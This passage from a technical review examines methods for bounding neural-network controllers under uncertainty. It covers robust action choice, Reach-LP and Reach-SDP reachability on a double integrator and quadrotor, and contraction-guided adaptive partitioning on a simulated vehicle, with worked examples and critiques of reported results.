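On one desktop processor, running the network and bounding all 11 scores took 1.85 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for running the network alone.

### When loose bounds pick the worse action

Suppose the other agent stands x metres to the left of the robot's path. The sensor reads x = 1 but can be wrong by 1 metre, so x lies in [0, 2]. The robot can turn left or go straight, and its network computes

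Q(x, left) = 0.8 − 0.5f(x) and Q(x, straight) = 0.1 + 0.05x,

where f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) is the saturating function from the first section.

| Action | True lowest score | Fast-Lin on [0, 2] | Fast-Lin on [0, 1] and [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Straight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the whole interval, Fast-Lin's upper bound on f is 1.5 instead of 1, so its lower bound for turning left is 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05. The rule therefore picks going straight, although turning left has the higher score at every x in [0, 2]. A robot that trusted its sensor would have chosen better. Cutting the interval at x = 1 makes the bounds exact, as before, and the rule picks left.

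The choice was wrong because the bounds were not equally loose. The bound for turning left was 0.25 too low, while the bound for going straight was exact. If both had been too low by the same amount, their order would have been right. This may be why tighter bounds often don't change the chosen action in practice. Everett and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with slower bounds from linear programming, and both led to the same action in over 99% of steps when the position uncertainty was below 0.1 metres. The chosen actions diverged when the uncertainty was larger.

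The rule also gives a certificate, which is an upper bound on how much reward the chosen action could lose compared with the best action for the true state. The best action scores at most the highest upper bound of any action, and the chosen action scores at least its own lower bound, so the loss is at most the difference between these bounds. After the cut in the example, the certificate for turning left is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The actual loss is zero, because left is best everywhere. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly would have shown this.

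### Seven seconds instead of nine

Without splitting, the robust rule reduced collisions when the measured position was noisy, but it could make the robot too cautious. Average reward fell once the robot allowed for errors of more than about 0.2 metres. In one scenario, when it allowed for errors of 2 metres, it moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

Loose bounds are one cause. For one action and a large region of possible positions, the lowest score found by dense sampling was 0.3, while the guaranteed lower bound was 0.16. Everett and colleagues suggest that cautious moves can also take the robot into situations unlike those in its training, where its scores are less reliable. Tighter bounds can't fix this second cause.

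In their partitioning paper, Everett and colleagues tackled this problem with the greedy partitioner, which always splits the cell whose bound looks worst. Using perfect measurements, they trained a Q-network with 11 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and 11 actions. They then allowed for an error of ±0.5 metres in the other agent's position at every step. The robot reached its goal in 9 seconds with unsplit bounds. With CROWN and splitting, it took 7 seconds and still avoided the other agent.

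The paper presents this as a 22% improvement in navigation efficiency, which is 2 seconds out of 9. The figure comes from one illustrated scenario, and the paper reports no average over other starting positions and no collision rate. The paper labels the unsplit method "CROWN/Fast-Lin". If that method was Fast-Lin, some of the gain could come from CROWN's better slopes rather than from splitting.

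Splitting also adds computation time to every decision. Bounding 100 cells one after another would take about a fifth of a second at 1.85 milliseconds each, the time measured earlier for a network of similar size.

Choosing an action takes less work than bounding all the scores tightly, since the rule needs only lower bounds. The procedure could also stop tightening an action's bound once sampling finds a score for that action below another action's guaranteed lowest score, because the first action then can't have the best worst case. In the example, turning left is guaranteed to score at least 0.3, and going straight scores 0.1 at x = 0, so evaluating that one point is enough to rule out going straight.

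### Two uncertain inputs out of eleven

The network's inputs describe the goal, the size of each agent, and the other agent's position and velocity. Only the two position coordinates were uncertain in the experiment. Each of the other nine inputs had a single known value, so splitting it would achieve nothing. With five pieces per axis, splitting only the position produces 25 cells, compared with 48,828,125 for splitting all 11 inputs.

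Assuming the other inputs are exact is convenient but not always realistic. A robot that estimates velocity from successive position readings will have errors in velocity too. Making both velocity coordinates uncertain would raise the count from 25 to 625.

A few independent uncertainties can affect many inputs. Everett and colleagues also tested the robust rule on the video game Pong, where the network receives 28,224 pixel values from the last four frames. Their adversary could only move the ball's image down by a whole number of pixels. If the shift is at most 7 pixels, there are 8 possible true states, so running the network on each of them gives the exact worst-case scores for the robust rule.

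The box must also contain the true state. If the sensor's errors are normally distributed, no finite box is certain to contain it. Everett and colleagues suggest a half-width of two standard deviations for 95% confidence, but that confidence applies to one reading. Over 50 independent readings of one coordinate, the chance that every error stays within two standard deviations is about 10%.

### Whether the scores are right

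As with the arm, the bound covers only the network's predictions, so if the network has learned to score a dangerous action as safe, the bound will repeat the mistake. Everett and colleagues assume in their proofs that training has found the optimal Q-values, though they acknowledge that real training won't find them exactly. If every score were within α of the true Q-value, lowering every bound by α would make the bounds valid for the true Q-values. The rule would still pick the same action, because every bound falls by the same amount, but a valid α is hard to find.

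Even if the Q-values were perfect, the real robot might receive less reward than the guaranteed lowest score. The network learned from exact measurements, so its Q-values estimate the reward for a robot that has exact measurements and acts optimally after the current step. The real robot will keep receiving noisy readings and choosing cautiously.

In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) use simulated runs to check a learned score that estimates whether a drone can reach a target without breaking a safety constraint. To certify a state, they simulate the learned controller from that state and require a safety margin large enough to cover runs from nearby states. They set the margin to the largest deviation among random pairs of nearby starting states. For one such margin, 1,582 pairs are enough to say with 99.9% confidence that a new pair will exceed it at most 1%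 of the time.

The result is a bound on the probability that the certificate labels an unsafe state as safe. The bound applies to states drawn at random from the same distribution as the samples, so an adversary who chooses the state could make errors more likely than the bound allows. When the drone is outside the certified regions, a controller based on a model of its motion takes over. In simulated drone races, this combination overtook an opponent safely more often than the baseline methods did.

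### From one decision to a whole run

A robot can make a defensible choice at every step and still reach a state where every choice is bad. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates methods that check single decisions from those that check whole runs. The tools for single decisions are more mature, while methods for whole runs still lack standard benchmarks.

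He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, measured both on the same robots. At each state along a run, they bounded the commands the network could give under a small sensor error. They then simulated nine commands from that range for one control interval and judged the state safe if none led to a collision. They describe this check as "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety", and their results show how much the check's verdicts can differ from closed-loop safety.

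| Training method | States judged safe | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, no safety constraint | 98.4% | 15.0% |
| RCPO, penalises average safety cost | 97.4% | 4.0% |
| VIA, limits cost in the worst runs | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| VIA on a physical robot | 99.2% | 8.0% |

TD3 passed the check at more states than RCPO but collided almost four times as often. VIA, the method that He and colleagues propose, passed about as often on a physical robot as in simulation, yet its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8%. One bad state is enough to make a run of up to 300 steps end in a collision, but it has little effect on a pass rate averaged over states.

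Another line of work certifies the reward for a whole run. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, use policy smoothing, which deliberately adds random noise to every observation. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the robot earns at least some reward C with probability p. If an adversary then also perturbs the observations, the probability of earning at least C is still no lower than

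Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ limits the total size of the perturbations over the run, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. With p = 95%, the guarantee is 74% when τ = σ and 36% when τ = 2σ. The probability p itself comes from repeated runs, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

The limit on the total makes this guarantee hard to apply to a sensor that is wrong at every step. An error of 0.5 metres in both position coordinates for 50 steps gives τ = 5 metres. The formula would guarantee little unless the robot could tolerate added noise of several metres. Wang and colleagues improve the trade-off by training Q-networks specifically for certification, and they report certified average rewards up to twice those of earlier training methods.

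A controller can earn a high average reward and still fail disastrously on rare runs. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that also penalises variation in reward between runs. They found that training a robot to avoid risk generally raised its certified bound, but too much caution lowered it again. Their derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the initial state. Like the bound of Wang and colleagues, theirs holds with high probability for a smoothed controller.

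A high certified reward does not rule out a collision either, because the reward can be high even if a few of many runs end in one. To prove that no run from a given set of starting states ends in a collision, an engineer also needs equations for how the robot and the other agent move.

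## A double integrator and a quadrotor: splitting the initial states of a feedback loop

The simplest plant on which to test such a proof is the double integrator, a mass that slides along a line while the controller pushes it forwards or backwards. Its state is a position p and a velocity v. With one-second steps, a command u gives the next state

p′ = p + v + u/2,

v′ = v + u.

The controller has to bring the mass to rest at p = 0. In *Reach-SDP* (2020), Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to do this by imitating 2,420 decisions of a model predictive controller, which plans ten steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. In 2021, Everett and colleagues used the same plant and training method to test whether splitting the set of starting states could make fast bounds tight enough to be useful.

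### Every command at every state

In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Johnson (2018) follow a set of states around the loop by alternating between two existing tools. They bound the network's commands over the current set, pass that range to a reachability routine for the plant, and repeat. As with the cart in the first section, this treats every command in the range as possible at every state in the set.

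The error compounds over several steps. Suppose the network computes u = −p/2 − v, with no limit on the command, and the mass starts with p in [2.5, 3] and v in [−0.25, 0.25]. The command then lies in [−1.75, −1]. Without the push from the command, the next position would lie in [2.25, 3.25], and adding half of any command in the range gives [1.375, 2.75]. The computed range of positions has widened from 0.5 to 1.375, while the true range after one step is only 0.625 wide. Each later step starts from a wider set, which allows a wider range of commands. The computed ranges here eventually grow about 2.6-fold per step, even though the controller steadily brings the mass to rest.

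### Substituting the command into the plant

Everett and colleagues' remedy, Reach-LP, keeps the command as a function of the state for as long as possible. Over the current set, CROWN bounds each command uⱼ between two linear functions of the state, Lⱼ(x) ≤ uⱼ ≤ Uⱼ(x). The plant must have the form x′ = Ax + Bu + c, where the matrices A and B and the vector c are known. Reach-LP then uses these linear functions to compute an upper bound on coordinate k of the next state.

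1. Check the sign of Bₖⱼ, which gives the effect of command j on coordinate k. If it is positive, replace uⱼ with Uⱼ(x), and if it is negative, replace uⱼ with Lⱼ(x).
2. Collect the terms in x. This gives x′ₖ ≤ m·x + n, where m combines the plant's own motion with the slopes of the controller's lines.
3. Maximise m·x + n over the current set. If the set has flat sides, this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

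Swapping U and L and minimising gives the lower bound. If the current set is a box with centre x̊ and half-widths εᵢ, no solver is necessary, because each coordinate simply moves to whichever end increases m·x:

max (m·x + n) = m·x̊ + n + Σ εᵢ|mᵢ|.

In the example, both of CROWN's lines equal −p/2 − v. Substituting them gives p′ = 0.75p + 0.5v, so m = (0.75, 0.5) and n = 0. The formula then gives 2.0625 ± 0.3125, or [1.75, 2.375], which is exact. The bound improves because substituting before taking extremes lets the −p/2 in the command cancel a quarter of the p in the plant's equation. For a real network the two lines differ, and the gap between them widens the interval.

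Everett and colleagues found that the formula for boxes gave the same sets as the linear program and computed five steps of the double integrator in 0.017 seconds instead of 0.229. The same method can bound the next state along any slanted direction, so it can produce a polygon instead of a box. Each extra side tightens the set and adds a fixed amount of computation.

Real actuators have limits, and cutting off a command at u_min and u_max is another nonlinear step. Hu and colleagues showed how to build it into the network with two more ReLUs:

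u = u_max − ReLU(u_max − u_min − ReLU(π(x) − u_min)),

where π(x) is the network's original output. CROWN then has to relax these two ReLUs as well, which can loosen the bounds. Everett and colleagues set the slope of their lower lines to zero, because other slopes could produce bounds outside the actuator's limits.

### The slower baseline

Hu and colleagues' Reach-SDP method also analyses the network and plant together, but it describes each ReLU with quadratic constraints instead of two lines. For an input z, the output y = ReLU(z) satisfies y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = yz. Further constraints relate the neurons to one another. A semidefinite program then searches for a weighted combination of these constraints that proves the tightest bound on the next state.

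Reach-SDP usually gives tighter sets than Reach-LP, but its computation grows quickly with the size of the network. For a network with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds. For a smaller network, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, Hu and colleagues used Reach-SDP without any splitting to prove that every trajectory starting in the box used above stays within the allowed range of states for six steps and ends with its position and velocity within 0.25 of zero.

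### A box around a box

Reach-LP still accumulates error because each step starts from the box from the previous step. The linear example shows this clearly, since the network contributes no error there. The table gives the width of the range of positions.

| Step | True width | Reach-LP | Commands first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 0.594 | 3.59 |
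| 3 | 0.102 | 0.602 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.600 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.600 | 61.3 |

After one step the true set is a slanted parallelogram. The box around it includes corners that no run can reach, and the second step is computed as if the system could be in them. This is known as the wrapping effect (Rober and How, 2024, *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*). Here it cancels the shrinking that the controller produces, so the box settles at a constant size while the true set keeps getting smaller.

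We can avoid the intermediate boxes by unrolling the loop, that is, by treating t copies of the network and plant as one deep network and bounding the state at step t directly in terms of the starting state. In the linear example this gives the true widths. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, prove that for a broad class of verifiers, unrolling never gives looser bounds than going step by step if both use the same relaxation of each neuron. The class includes verifiers that work backwards from the output, such as CROWN. They also give a counterexample from outside the class, in which a method that carries its lines forwards from the input does worse on the unrolled loop.

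The drawback of unrolling is that the network to analyse gets deeper with every step. *Polyhedral Enclosures*, a 2025 paper on nonlinear plants, identifies scalability as the key challenge for unrolling, and *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) still repeats the one-step bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) combines the two approaches, using one pass of step-by-step boxes to set up the relaxations for an unrolled analysis. For linear plants, boxes can also be replaced with sets that can slant. Zhang and Xu (2022) use such sets in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* to compute both exact reachable sets and over-approximations.

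### Splitting the starting states

Everett and colleagues reduce the error by splitting X₀, the set of starting states. The simplest version cuts X₀ into a uniform grid and follows each cell through all the steps as if it were the whole starting set. The estimate of the reachable set at each step is the union of the cells' boxes. The soundness proof is the same as for a single network. Every run starts in some cell, so its state at step t lies in that cell's box for step t.

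Smaller cells help because CROWN's lines fit the network more closely over a smaller set, and because a box around a smaller parallelogram has smaller empty corners. The linear example shows only the second effect, since the lines are already exact. With a 4-by-4 grid of starting cells, each cell's box after five steps is 0.15 wide in position and 0.075 in velocity. The 16 boxes overlap heavily and together span 0.175 by 0.087, compared with 0.6 by 0.3 without splitting. Relative to the smallest box around the true set, the excess area falls from about 330 to about 27 times the true area.

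Splitting also helps the method that bounds the commands first, but its bounds remain far too loose to use. The same 16 cells reduce its excess from about 6 million times the true area to about 380,000 times. Since each cell's box grows about 2.6-fold per step, keeping the boxes equally small for one more step takes about 2.6 times as many cells along each axis, or nearly seven times as many in two dimensions.

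The grid cuts the states only once, at the start. A cell that later passes through a region where the network changes sharply can swell, and this method has no way to cut it again. (Later methods can split again during the run.)

### Choosing which starting cells to cut

A uniform grid also uses computation on starting states that were never a problem. Everett and colleagues therefore adapted their greedy partitioner to the closed loop. It always cuts the cell whose bound looks worst. The new version simulates random starting states through all the steps and draws a box around the simulated states at each step. Each call to Reach-LP or another closed-loop propagator computes a cell's reachable sets for all the steps. A cell needs no further cutting only if these sets lie inside the simulated boxes at every step. The partitioner can choose the next cell to cut by comparing only the sets at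 the last step.

The procedure checks its budget only between cuts, so it avoids the flaw in the 2020 listing for the robot arm, which could drop a cell after taking it off the list. A cut takes more computation here than for a single network because each half needs a complete run. Ranking cells by the last step alone could also waste cuts when the difficulty comes earlier. For example, a cell that swells as it passes an obstacle and then shrinks near the goal would rank low even though it is the one blocking the proof.

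Everett and colleagues' figures show the starting set split into cells of different sizes and the bounds tightening around the simulated states. They don't report errors for this partitioner or compare it with a uniform grid, so their numerical results don't measure how much the greedy choice helps in a closed loop.

### Five steps, six methods

The main experiment uses a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each and follows the double integrator for five steps.

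| Method | Network and plant | Starting cells | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, commands first | separate | 1 | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Simulation-guided IBP, commands first | separate | 1 | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | together | 1 | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, split | together | 16 | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | together | 1 | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, split | together | 16 | 670.26 | 12 |

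The error is the area of the computed box divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. The figures are presumably for the fifth step, since every method gets worse over time. An error of 34 means the box has 35 times the area, so it is roughly six times too wide in each direction. The box is about 40 times too wide for unsplit Reach-LP and about 800 times too wide for CROWN with commands first.

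These numbers understate how useful the bounds are, because a certificate depends on whether the box fits inside the goal. As the controller gathers the states into a smaller region, the area in the denominator shrinks, so even a modest box can be hundreds of times too large. In the linear example, a box of 0.6 by 0.3 had an excess of 330.

The second row shows that splitting cannot make up for analyzing the network and the dynamics separately. That method, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2020, splits the network's input at every step to get tight bounds on the commands. This reduces the error about ninefold from the first row, but the method still assumes that any command within the bounds can occur at any state. Reach-LP without splitting is 44 times more accurate and takes a fiftieth of the time.

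Splitting the starting set into 16 cells makes Reach-LP take about 15 times as long and reduces its error 47-fold. The paper highlights that this split version is about five times tighter than unsplit Reach-SDP and 150 times faster. When both methods use 16 cells, Reach-SDP is almost three times as accurate, but it takes over eleven minutes, while Reach-LP takes a quarter of a second. In the 43 seconds that unsplit Reach-SDP needs, Reach-LP could process about 2,600 cells, or some 50 per axis, although the paper doesn't test such a fine grid.

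The exact errors depend on details of the setup. An earlier conference paper, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), reported errors of 848 for Reach-LP, 20 for split Reach-LP and 19 for split Reach-SDP, so the two split methods were practically equal there. Switching to the faster formula for boxes cannot explain the change in the errors, because it returns the same sets.

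The conference paper also describes the reach-and-avoid test more clearly than the journal version. The velocity had to stay below 0.35 throughout, and after five steps the position and velocity both had to be within 0.25 of zero. Reach-SDP proved this with and without splitting, but Reach-LP was inconclusive until splitting was added. The journal version widens the goal to allow positions within 0.5 of zero and says that "Reach-LP and Reach-SDP-Partition" verify the task. The word "Partition" may be missing after "Reach-LP", since the same sentence stresses the importance of tight sets. In that case, only the two split methods passed.

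### A quadrotor with noisy sensors

So far, the controller has received the exact state and the plant has followed its equations exactly. Reach-LP can allow for errors in both if they have known limits. Sensor noise makes the network's input y differ from the true state, so CROWN's lines must hold over a slightly larger box that contains every possible reading. Process noise, such as a gust of wind, adds directly to the next state. To bound each coordinate of the next state, the method includes the largest effect that sensor error can have through the controller's lines and the plant, plus the worst process error. The bounds hold for every sequence of errors within the limits, even one that an adversary chooses, so the method doesn't need the errors' probabilities.

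Everett and colleagues tested this on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, using a model with six states, three for position and three for velocity. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and its commands represent pitch, roll and thrust. Each sensor reading could be wrong by up to 0.001, and process noise could add up to 0.005 to the rate of change of each state. Computing the sets for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, took 0.11 seconds without splitting. Hu and colleagues had proved that a similar quadrotor reaches a goal region after one second, but their method doesn't account for noise.

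Splitting the starting states cannot remove the width that noise adds, because new noise enters at every step for every cell. If the linear double integrator had process noise of up to 0.005 in each coordinate per step, Reach-LP's range of positions after five steps would be 0.058 wider for each cell, however small the cell was. That is little compared with the unsplit width of 0.6, but with 100 cells per axis it would be nearly all of the width of each cell's range.

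The quadrotor guarantee also depends on the model. The equations treat the tangents of the pitch and roll angles as commands, which makes the plant linear but assumes that the drone can tilt instantly. They advance time in 0.1-second steps with Euler's method, which assumes that the rates of change stay constant during each step. The computed sets therefore cover the states of this simplified model at 12 moments, not the positions of a real drone in between. For plants with polynomial terms, Everett and colleagues add a semidefinite relaxation of the plant itself. They tried it on the Duffing oscillator, whose restoring force includes a cubic term, and got looser bounds than for the linear plants.

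### Why 270 states are not 270 axes to split

The largest plant in the paper is a model of one component of the International Space Station, with 270 states and three commands. Reach-LP computed its reachable sets in about 25 seconds on average. The propagator can handle this many states because the work for one cell grows only moderately with the number of coordinates. The formula for a box needs one sum over the coordinates of the current state for each coordinate of the next state.

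The paper mentions no splitting in this experiment. Halving the starting range of all 270 coordinates once would produce 2²⁷⁰ cells, a number with 82 digits. Only coordinates that are uncertain at the start need to be split, but halving even eight of them once would produce 256 cells, which would take almost two hours at 25 seconds each. The paper also doesn't report an error or a safety property for the station, so it's unclear whether the sets computed without splitting are tight enough to prove anything useful.

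The problem already appears with six states. Everett and colleagues timed the quadrotor with 16 starting cells, which took 1.7 seconds, but halving each of the six axes once takes 64. Using four cells per axis, as on the double integrator, would require 4,096 cells and take about seven and a half minutes at 0.11 seconds per cell.

Rober and How measured the time and memory splitting took for a wheeled robot with only three states, its two position coordinates and its heading. The robot had to pass two round obstacles over 52 steps. The proof needed a 6 × 6 × 18 grid of starting cells, which meant computing 33,696 sets. The run took 540 seconds and used all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. They found this grid by trial and error and did not test a guided partitioner, which might have needed fewer cells.

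Rober and How's own method, CARV, proved the same robot safe in 9.3 seconds without splitting. It computes one box per step and ignores the wrapping effect until a box touches an obstacle, which first happened at step 35. It then goes back and recomputes the sets by unrolling up to ten steps at a time. Unrolling from the start at every step ran out of memory after 40 steps, and unrolling every ten steps on a fixed schedule took 9.7 seconds but left two boxes touching an obstacle. When Rober and How made the obstacles larger, the grid of 648 cells still gave a proof with 0.11 added to each radius, while CARV succeeded with up to 0.29 added when allowed to unroll up to 24 steps.

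## A simulated vehicle: choosing during the run when and where to split

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) describes a partitioner that keeps splitting cells after the start of a run to deal with those that grow partway through. It measures how fast each cell is growing and splits the ones that are about to become too wide.

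Their main example is a simulated vehicle with four states: two position coordinates p_x and p_y, a heading φ and a speed v. The network commands a force u₁ and a front-wheel angle u₂. The plant's equations are

dp_x/dt = v cos(φ + β), dp_y/dt = v sin(φ + β),

dφ/dt = (v/ℓ) sin β, dv/dt = u₁,

where ℓ is a fixed length and β, the slip angle, depends on u₂. The network has two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. It imitates a model predictive controller that steers to the origin around a circular obstacle, and its training data came from 65,000 simulated runs. It issues a new command every 0.25 seconds, and the test lasts 1.25 seconds, or five commands. At the start, both position coordinates lie between 7.9 and 8.1, the heading is within 0.01 radians of −120°, and the speed is between 1.99 and 2.01.

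### Following a box through continuous time

This plant moves continuously and nonlinearly, so Reach-LP's one-step formula doesn't apply. The 2023 method builds on mixed monotone reachability, which Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, adapted to neural controllers. It follows the lower and upper end of each coordinate's range as if they were the states of a system twice the size, called the embedding system. For a plant dx/dt = f(x), the ideal rules are:

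- The lower end of coordinate i moves at the smallest value of fᵢ on the face of the box where xᵢ is at its lower end.
- The upper end moves at the largest value of fᵢ on the opposite face.

Each face of the box moves outwards at least as fast as any state on it, so no run can escape, and one simulation of the embedding system bounds every run that starts in the box. The exact extremes are often hard to compute, so in practice a formula called a decomposition function gives safe bounds on them. For the vehicle with its wheels straight, the lower end of p_x initially moves at −1.022 and the upper end at −0.978, so the range widens by about 0.045 per second.

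Taking the extremes over only the faces, rather than the whole box, can make the box shrink instead of grow. For dx/dt = −x on [1, 2], the lower end starts moving at −1 and the upper end at −2, so the box shrinks like e^(−t), which is exact. With extremes over the whole box, the lower end would start moving at −2 and the upper end at −1, and the box would grow like e^t.

The method also bounds the commands separately on each face of the box. It computes CROWN's two linear functions once for the whole box and then evaluates them on each face. On the vehicle, Jafarpour and colleagues found that this gave much smaller boxes than using one command range for the whole box, and took about as long. Running CROWN again for every face took much longer and gave similarly small boxes.

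### Measuring growth and deciding to cut

A box of width w becomes about e^(ct)w wide after time t, where c is the box's contraction rate. The box shrinks when c is negative. In the example above, c = −1.

The rate describes the computed box, not the true set. Under dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁, a square of states rotates without changing size. But each side of the computed box grows at a rate equal to the length of the other side, so the box has c = 1. This is the wrapping effect in continuous time.

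An engineer first chooses the largest acceptable width εᵢ for each coordinate. A cell's relative width W is the largest ratio of its width in a coordinate to that coordinate's εᵢ, so a cell with W above 1 is too wide. The algorithm then processes each cell at the start of every control interval.

1. Bound the network over the cell with CROWN, or reuse the linear functions from a larger cell that contains it.
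2. Run the embedding system for a fraction γ of the interval, and divide the new W by the old one to get a growth factor C.
3. Predict the relative width at the end of the interval as C^(1/γ) × W, which assumes that the growth continues at the same rate.
4. If the prediction exceeds 1 and the cell is above the depth limit, go back to the start of the interval, halve the cell along every coordinate, and repeat the procedure for each piece.
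5. Otherwise, run the embedding system to the end of the interval.

The vehicle experiments use γ = 0.1, so each check covers 0.025 seconds. Suppose the width limit for position is 0.2 and a cell is 0.1 wide. If the cell widens by 4% during the check, its predicted width is 0.1 × 1.04¹⁰ = 0.148, and the algorithm leaves it whole. If it widens by 8%, its predicted width is 0.216, so the algorithm splits it.

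Each cut of a vehicle cell produces 2⁴ = 16 pieces. In the experiments only the positions have width limits, so heading and speed never trigger a cut, but every cut still halves them.

The algorithm never merges cells, so their number can never fall, even if the controller later shrinks them all. It carries each piece forward separately and returns the union of their boxes. It draws a box around the pieces of a cut cell only so that CROWN can bound the network over all of them together. The method of Jafarpour and colleagues instead wraps all the cells in one box after every control interval and cuts that box into a fresh grid. This keeps the number of cells constant but adds states that no run can reach.

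### Fewer cells for the network than for the plant

CROWN usually takes most of the computation, so Harapanahalli and colleagues set separate depth limits for the cells used to track the plant's state (D_p) and the cells on which CROWN runs (D_N). In four dimensions, one round of cuts gives 16 cells and two rounds give 256. With D_p = 2 and D_N = 1, the method tracks the plant's state with up to 256 cells but uses CROWN to bound the network over at most 16 larger cells.

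A larger cell's linear functions remain valid on the smaller cells inside it, and evaluating them there gives a narrower range of commands. The gap between the upper and lower functions remains, and reducing it usually requires running CROWN on the smaller cell.

The table compares the algorithm with splitting the starting set uniformly to the same depth. "Volume" means the volume of the smallest box containing the final set.

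| Position limit | D_p, D_N | Time (seconds) | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, uniform cuts | 2, 1 | 1.85 | 1.988 |
| 0.2 | 2, 1 | 1.58 | 1.689 |
| 0.25 | 2, 1 | 1.24 | 1.846 |
| none, uniform cuts | 2, 2 | 4.27 | 0.803 |
| 0.2 | 2, 2 | 3.33 | 0.787 |
| 0.25 | 2, 2 | 2.64 | 0.986 |

Guided cuts always saved time, but they didn't always give a tighter result. With D_N = 2 and a limit of 0.25, the guided run took 38% less time than the uniform run but produced a volume 23% larger. Raising D_N from 1 to 2 mattered more than the choice of cells. It more than halved the volume in the uniform run and in the guided run with a limit of 0.2, but roughly doubled the time.

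The uniform rows give a rough idea of how much time sharing saves. If each kind of cell adds time in proportion to its number, CROWN takes about 9% of the running time with 16 network cells and 60% with 256.

Waiting to cut can give a smaller final set than cutting everything at the start. One likely reason is that loose bounds on the network widen every cell as the run goes on, and a later cut divides this added width too. But by the time of the cut, the box may already contain states that no run can reach, and cutting it does not remove them.

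### The guarantee and its assumptions

Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a bound on how far the ends of a cell's box can be from any true run that starts in the cell. At time t, the distance is at most

e^(ct)E₀ + [(e^(ct) − 1)/c] × (ℓ_u E_N + ℓ_w E_w).

E₀ is the largest distance from the true starting state to the ends of the starting box. E_N is the largest error in the network's bounds, and E_w is the largest distance from the actual disturbance to the ends of its allowed range. The constants ℓ_u and ℓ_w measure how strongly the plant responds to commands and disturbances, and c is the worst contraction rate over the region the boxes cover. Over 1.25 seconds, the starting error grows twelvefold if c = 2 per second and shrinks to 8% of its initial size if c = −2 per second.

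Cutting plant cells reduces E₀, and cutting network cells reduces E_N. Cutting can also lower c by confining each cell to a region where the plant behaves better. Neither kind of cut reduces E_w.

The exact c is hard to compute, so a second theorem bounds it by the plant's rate plus ℓ_u times the sensitivity of the network's bounds. The added term is never negative, so this estimate doesn't account for any stabilising effect of the controller. For the double integrator in continuous time, the plant's term alone is 1, so the estimate predicts growth whatever the controller does. The theorems also don't establish how good the partitioner's choices are, or that guided cuts beat a uniform grid.

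The proof assumes that the network updates its command continuously, but the algorithm holds each command for a whole interval. This affects soundness as well as accuracy, because a state can reach a face of the box under a command that the network computed elsewhere in the box. Suppose dx/dt = u, and the controller computes u = −2x and holds that value for one second. From [0, 1], the true states end in [−1, 0]. The printed formulas keep the lower end at 0 and move the upper end from 1 to −1, which leaves an empty box. With u = −kx and a holding time of 0.25 seconds, this failure requires k above 4. The paper includes no corresponding check for the vehicle's network. Using the command range for the whole starting box would be sound for any holding time but would give looser bounds.

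The numerical solution leaves another gap. The theorem applies to the exact solution of the embedding system, but the experiments approximate that solution with Euler steps of 0.01 seconds and add no margin for the error.

### Against uniform and greedy splitting

Harapanahalli and colleagues also ran their algorithm on the double integrator, using a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons and five one-second steps. This plant moves in discrete steps, so the problem with held commands doesn't arise. They compared the algorithm with Reach-LP under uniform and greedy splitting, and with the Lipschitz branch-and-bound method of Entesari and colleagues, each at a coarse and a fine setting.

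| Method | Coarse: time (s) | Coarse: area | Fine: time (s) | Fine: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided | 0.079 | 0.10 | 0.833 | 0.0075 |
| Same propagator, uniform cuts | 0.259 | 0.15 | 1.466 | 0.0090 |
| Reach-LP, uniform | 0.212 | 0.15 | 3.149 | 0.010 |
| Reach-LP, greedy | 0.913 | 0.53 | 2.164 | 0.088 |
| Lipschitz branch and bound | 0.956 | 0.54 | 3.681 | 0.012 |

The contraction-guided method was faster and tighter than every alternative at both settings. The fine settings in the first two rows are the best test of the splitting rule, because both use the same propagator and the same depth limits, D_p = 6 and D_N = 2. At these settings, guided cuts took 43% less time and gave a 17% smaller area. The gains over Reach-LP are larger partly because the guided method uses far fewer network bounds than plant cells.

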